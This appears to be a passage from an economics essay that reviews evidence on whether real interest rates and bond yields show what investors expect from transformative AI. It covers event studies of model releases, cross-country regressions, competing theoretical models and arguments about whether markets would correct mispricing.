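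JPMorgan Private Bank takes a position between the two, arguing that higher yields reflect expected productivity growth. Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, made a similar argument in a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote. Barr expected AI to increase investment and households to save less in anticipation of higher wages, and he had raised his estimate of r* "modestly" because of higher productivity. This is close to the essay's mechanism, but an extra percentage point of growth is far less than 30% a year. By contrast, Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, thinks that AI will hold inflation down and so allow lower rates. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that AI may reduce real rates over the medium term, because uncertainty makes people save more and because investors expect better public finances.

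On the fiscal side, Lustig (2026) argues that Treasuries are losing their special status. Investors around the world used to accept a lower yield on them because they were safe and tended to do well when shares fell, but this premium has eroded in the last few years. If it disappears, the government has to pay more to borrow even if expectations of economic growth stay the same. We can test this explanation against corporate bonds. A loss of confidence in Treasuries should raise their yields relative to those on the safest companies' bonds, whereas heavy bond issuance by AI companies should do the opposite.

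Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has used the November sell-off in AI shares as a test. If enthusiasm for AI keeps yields high, they should fall when that enthusiasm fades. Neither outcome would be strong evidence, however. Yields often fall in a sell-off simply because investors move money from shares into Treasuries. If yields stay high, it may be because companies with half-built data centres must keep borrowing whatever their share price. Higher real yields can also push down the shares of AI companies, whose profits are mostly expected far in the future. A month of falling AI shares and rising yields would therefore be consistent even with the theory of Halperin and colleagues.

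## Can bond yields show what investors expect from AI?

Bond yields can show what investors expect from AI only if expected growth and long-term real rates are reliably linked. Earlier studies mostly found a weak or negative link, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the way those studies measured real rates. Researchers usually took the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracted an inflation forecast based only on past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have forecast 3.7% inflation for the coming year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so its estimate of the real rate would have been one percentage point too low.

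In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' 10-year inflation forecasts from ordinary 10-year yields. They adjusted for default risk and compared the real rates with the growth that the same forecasters expected over ten years. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose for each extra point of expected growth in consumption or GDP.

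| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP | Ordinary bonds: consumption | Ordinary bonds: GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All 16 estimates are positive, and 15 are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels. The estimates based on changes average 0.53, so an extra percentage point of expected growth is associated with a real rate about half a point higher. That is about half the response that "AGI and the EMH" assumed by setting σ to 1.

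Whether σ is 1 or 0.53 makes little difference to the yield on a long bond if AI causes explosive growth. Suppose transformative AI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year. Under the essay's other assumptions, the yield on a bond that makes one payment in 30 years rises by about 2.6 points if σ is 1 and by 2.3 points if it is 0.53. With either value, the payment is worth little to someone who has lived through a decade or two of 30% growth. The choice matters more for a modest speed-up, where the lower value halves the effect. Two extra points of growth a year, a large increase by historical standards, would then add only about one point to real yields. The 30-year yield rose by that much between the end of 2022 and the start of 2026.

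The regressions are better evidence that expected growth raises real rates than that yields can be used to infer what investors expect. Expected growth explains at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, so most rises have some other cause. Chow and colleagues also dropped cases where the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between surveys, to exclude noisy observations, so their evidence on short-run changes comes from small revisions. Transformative AI would mean a revision of 28 points.

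"AGI and the EMH" also fits a line relating real yields to later growth. Given the American 10-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, the line predicts growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, though the paper warns readers not to take this figure too seriously. A yield of 2.95% would predict about 4% a year, which would be remarkable over a decade but is far below 30%.

Chow and colleagues planned to show that higher expected growth raises interest rates by using announcements of new patents, which change expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy. The introduction to their 2023 draft lists this test as evidence, but the results section contains only a sentence stating the finding and the words "In progress". The draft's causal claim therefore rested on correlations. By December 2024 the paper had been retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest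 rates*, and its abstract still claimed causation, now citing only the cross-country data. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) describes the June 2026 version more cautiously, as finding that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth.

The horizon matters because the direction of causation between real rates and growth depends on it. When a central bank raises its policy rate, firms and workers can't adjust all prices and wages at once, so the real rate rises, people spend less, and growth slows. If prices were fully flexible, inflation would rise to match and the real rate wouldn't change. Over a decade or more, prices do adjust, and faster growth raises real rates. A study that mixes short and long horizons can easily find no link between real rates and growth.

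### What yields do when a new model comes out

If "AGI and the EMH" is right, real yields should rise on news that AI is progressing faster than investors thought. Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell found the opposite when they studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too. An earlier version of the study, limited to releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. Christensen and Rudebusch found a fall in the natural rate.

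To test whether the falls in yields could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and checked how often yields moved as much around them. With windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, falls this large were rare, with a p-value of 0.039 after allowing for the many maturities tested. With 30 days on each side, the p-value is 0.13, which is not significant. A second test, which shifts the yield data backwards and forwards against the release dates, gives p-values of 0.08 and 0.15. The evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small, with only 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025.

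Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The fall in yields is concentrated around the 17 releases where their median forecast moved earlier (p-values of 0.007 and 0.040 for the shorter and longer windows). Yields showed no significant change around the other 13, where the forecast moved later. In the shorter window, the 10-year real yield tended to fall more when the forecast moved earlier by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. In the longer window, the correlation is 0.22 and not significant.

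Yields did not rise after disappointing releases, which is odd, but Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. A separate Metaculus forecast of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" dates and 1.3 points around the others. Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 moved much differently from chance around either kind of release. This is also odd, because AI news big enough to shift the Treasury market for weeks should arguably have moved the shares of the main supplier of AI chips.

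Andrews and Farboodi then asked what beliefs could produce such a fall. They found that the interest rates bond prices imply for the period beyond the next ten years fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, relative to other dates. In a simple model with σ = 2, this could mean that investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. It could also mean that they kept their growth forecast but cut by 0.098 percentage points the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. A mixture of the two would also fit.

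The figures are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, from a normal 2% to about 0.5%. The annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, which is impossible unless investors started with a probability at least that high or raised their estimates between releases. A starting probability of around 3% a year would match Cotra's forecast, but "AGI and the EMH" argued that yields in January 2023 were too low for investors to believe that forecast. Andrews and Farboodi find their own estimates surprisingly large and regard the model's assumptions as implausible. They also found that ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS of the same maturity. A smaller chance of doom or limitless plenty can't explain that by itself, because either outcome would make both kinds of bond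 equally worthless.

Building on an earlier draft by Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) that yields fell around releases of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own servers, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reading is that investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight in this period, the fall in yields around "faster" releases remained but became less statistically significant.

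"AGI and the EMH" inferred from the low yields of January 2023 that investors thought transformative AI was far off. If good news about AI lowers yields, that inference fails, and the later rise would suggest, if anything, that investors had become less hopeful about transformative AI. How much weight this objection deserves depends on whether there is a credible reason for AI to lower yields.

### Reasons for AI to lower yields, or leave them alone

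Uncertainty about AI could lower real rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or ruin them may save more as a precaution. In a standard version of the Ramsey rule that includes this effect, the real rate falls by half of σ² times the variance of growth. With σ = 1, the effect would cancel one extra point of expected growth only if the standard deviation of annual growth rose to about 14 points, far more than rich countries experience in peacetime. At higher values of σ, a smaller standard deviation would be enough. Andrews and Farboodi looked for the effect around model releases and found almost none.

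A more serious challenge is that AI could raise growth while lowering the safe interest rate, depending on who gets the money. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model, growth rises to 11% but the safe rate falls to near zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and may expect their wages to lose value, so they expect to become poorer while the economy gets richer. They want to save and will accept a low return for safety. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, and long-term yields barely react even when Maresca assumes very rapid adoption of AI.

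This seriously weakens the argument from low yields, since a 30-year real yield of 1.6% would then be compatible with investors fully expecting AI to quintuple the growth rate. It also means that the later rise in yields could not be explained by AI. However, 11% growth is far less than 30%, and the result depends on the gains bypassing the people who price bonds. If governments taxed AI profits and distributed the proceeds, the essay's prediction should largely hold again.

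Maresca (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. He assumed that AI would take over all human work and that each household would control a share of the AI labour in proportion to the capital it held when AI arrived. Households therefore compete to build up capital before then. Bonds don't count towards that share, so households will hold them only if they pay enough to make up for the AI labour forgone. Under timelines based on Cotra's, the one-year interest rate in his model is 9.9%, compared with 3.1% without this competition, and the 30-year rate is 12.2% instead of 7.2%. Under Metaculus timelines, which put more weight on the next few years, the one-year rate exceeds 16%.

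Nobody gets ahead in this race, because all the households start equal and save equally. They also save around 80% of national output, which Maresca admits is extreme. But if even a weaker version of this race is realistic, low yields are stronger evidence for long timelines than "AGI and the EMH" supposed, and the rise since 2022 implies an even smaller change in beliefs about AI. The two models come from the same economist and start from the same technology, but the direction of the effect on yields depends on whether savers compete for a stake in AI or move into safe assets, which economists can't observe in advance.

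Low yields could be compatible with widespread optimism about AI. Even if most people gain, the richest may gain most, and rich households save a larger share of what they have. The economist Ricardo Caballero, in a 2026 model that Andrews and Farboodi summarize, argues that an AI boom can therefore increase savings enough to lower interest rates, which in turn supports the high share prices that created the wealth.

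Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a fiscal explanation. In their account, good news about AI makes Treasuries safer because faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the federal debt easier to service. Investors then accept a lower yield even as they raise their growth forecasts. The theory fits Lustig's view that doubts about the public finances have pushed yields up, but the evidence around model releases gives it less support. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default mostly moved no more than it would by chance. They also found that yields on safe corporate bonds fell, though a healthier economy could have made companies safer too.

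Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions whether growth would make extra money matter less, on the grounds that "economic growth" is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues discuss a related argument by the economist Philip Trammell. If growth took the form of 30% more of everything we already buy, each extra dollar would soon be worth little. But if AI brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want money after its arrival as badly as they do now, so they would have no reason to save less beforehand. The same goes for people who care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues accept these exceptions but point out that they apply only to aligned AI. People who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save for new goods, so a serious fear of extinction should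 still raise yields.

Fed officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates, partly because they mean different rates. Michael Barr's argument for higher rates is about the natural rate, while Kevin Warsh's argument for cuts is about inflation and the policy rate. Warsh's new colleagues are less sure about those cuts, according to the newspaper column *Will the AI boom lead to lower interest rates?* (2026). Barr and Warsh could both be right if AI holds prices down while long-term real yields rise.

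So far the evidence favours Barr, if only slightly. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, finds that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, that weaker housing investment offsets this for now, and that any fall in inflation due to AI is not yet evident. The best precedent is probably the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years instead of 1.7%. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, infers from it that real rates in August 2026 were lower than they would be if another such boom were under way. By then, yields on new 30-year TIPS had only just returned to a level last seen during the earlier boom. Judging by this precedent, even the yields of 2026 do not clearly show that investors expect a repeat of the 1990s, let alone anything transformative.

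### Would anyone correct the price?

All of this assumes that investors who know better can profit by moving yields to the right level. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, disputes this. He argues that investors who expect transformative AI soon also expect to be either dead or very rich soon, so winning a bet on it would be worth little to them. Jakob compares the bet to a machine that pays out $100 the day after AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on the last day gets nothing of value from it, so nobody should pay for it the day before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine's price falls to zero.

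A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the essay's appendix, made a similar point about incentives. Fund managers earn fees by making clients richer, and none is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to spend beforehand.

"AGI and the EMH" suggested betting that rates would rise, or simply borrowing while rates were low. The bet can pay off before AI arrives, because other investors may change their minds earlier and push yields up while money is still useful. This is a good answer to the objection that the bet pays only once money is no longer useful. Suppose an investor puts the chance of AI arriving at 5% a year and thinks bond investors will change their minds within five years. There is a 77% chance that AI will not have arrived by then, so the expected profit is still worth having. The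 fund manager's client would be happy with the trade too. But Jakob is right that the trade is useless for somebody who expects AI within two years and thinks other investors will notice only at the last minute. The essay claimed that short timelines were what markets ruled out most firmly.

Borrowing to spend works even if nobody else ever changes their mind. A couple who expect the world to end in 2030 can take out a long mortgage and enjoy the money now, whatever yields do. But this hardly affects yields, because banks limit how much people can borrow and even billionaires can only increase their own consumption so far. Jakob puts the world's assets at $500 trillion or more and estimates that something like tens of millions of people would have to change their saving to move interest rates. So borrowing makes sense for believers, but it doesn't ensure that bond prices reflect what they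 know.

A commenter who knew many investors with short timelines told Jakob that they were betting on AI through shares, where the returns were better, and sometimes through cheap 30-year mortgages. These investors thought property might well keep its value after AGI. Jakob agreed that this made a difference, but it also weakens the essay's prediction. If savings still matter after AI arrives, investors have a reason to bet on AI but less reason to demand a high yield on a 30-year bond.

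If Jakob's objection holds, yields reflect the expectations of ordinary savers in rich countries. Low yields then show only that most households do not expect AI to kill them or make them rich, which was already clear. They do not show what the best-informed investors think. An AI-driven rise in yields also becomes less plausible, since it would require millions of people to spend more and save less because of what they expected from AI. If AI caused the 2023 rise in the way the essay describes, figures for household saving should show that change.
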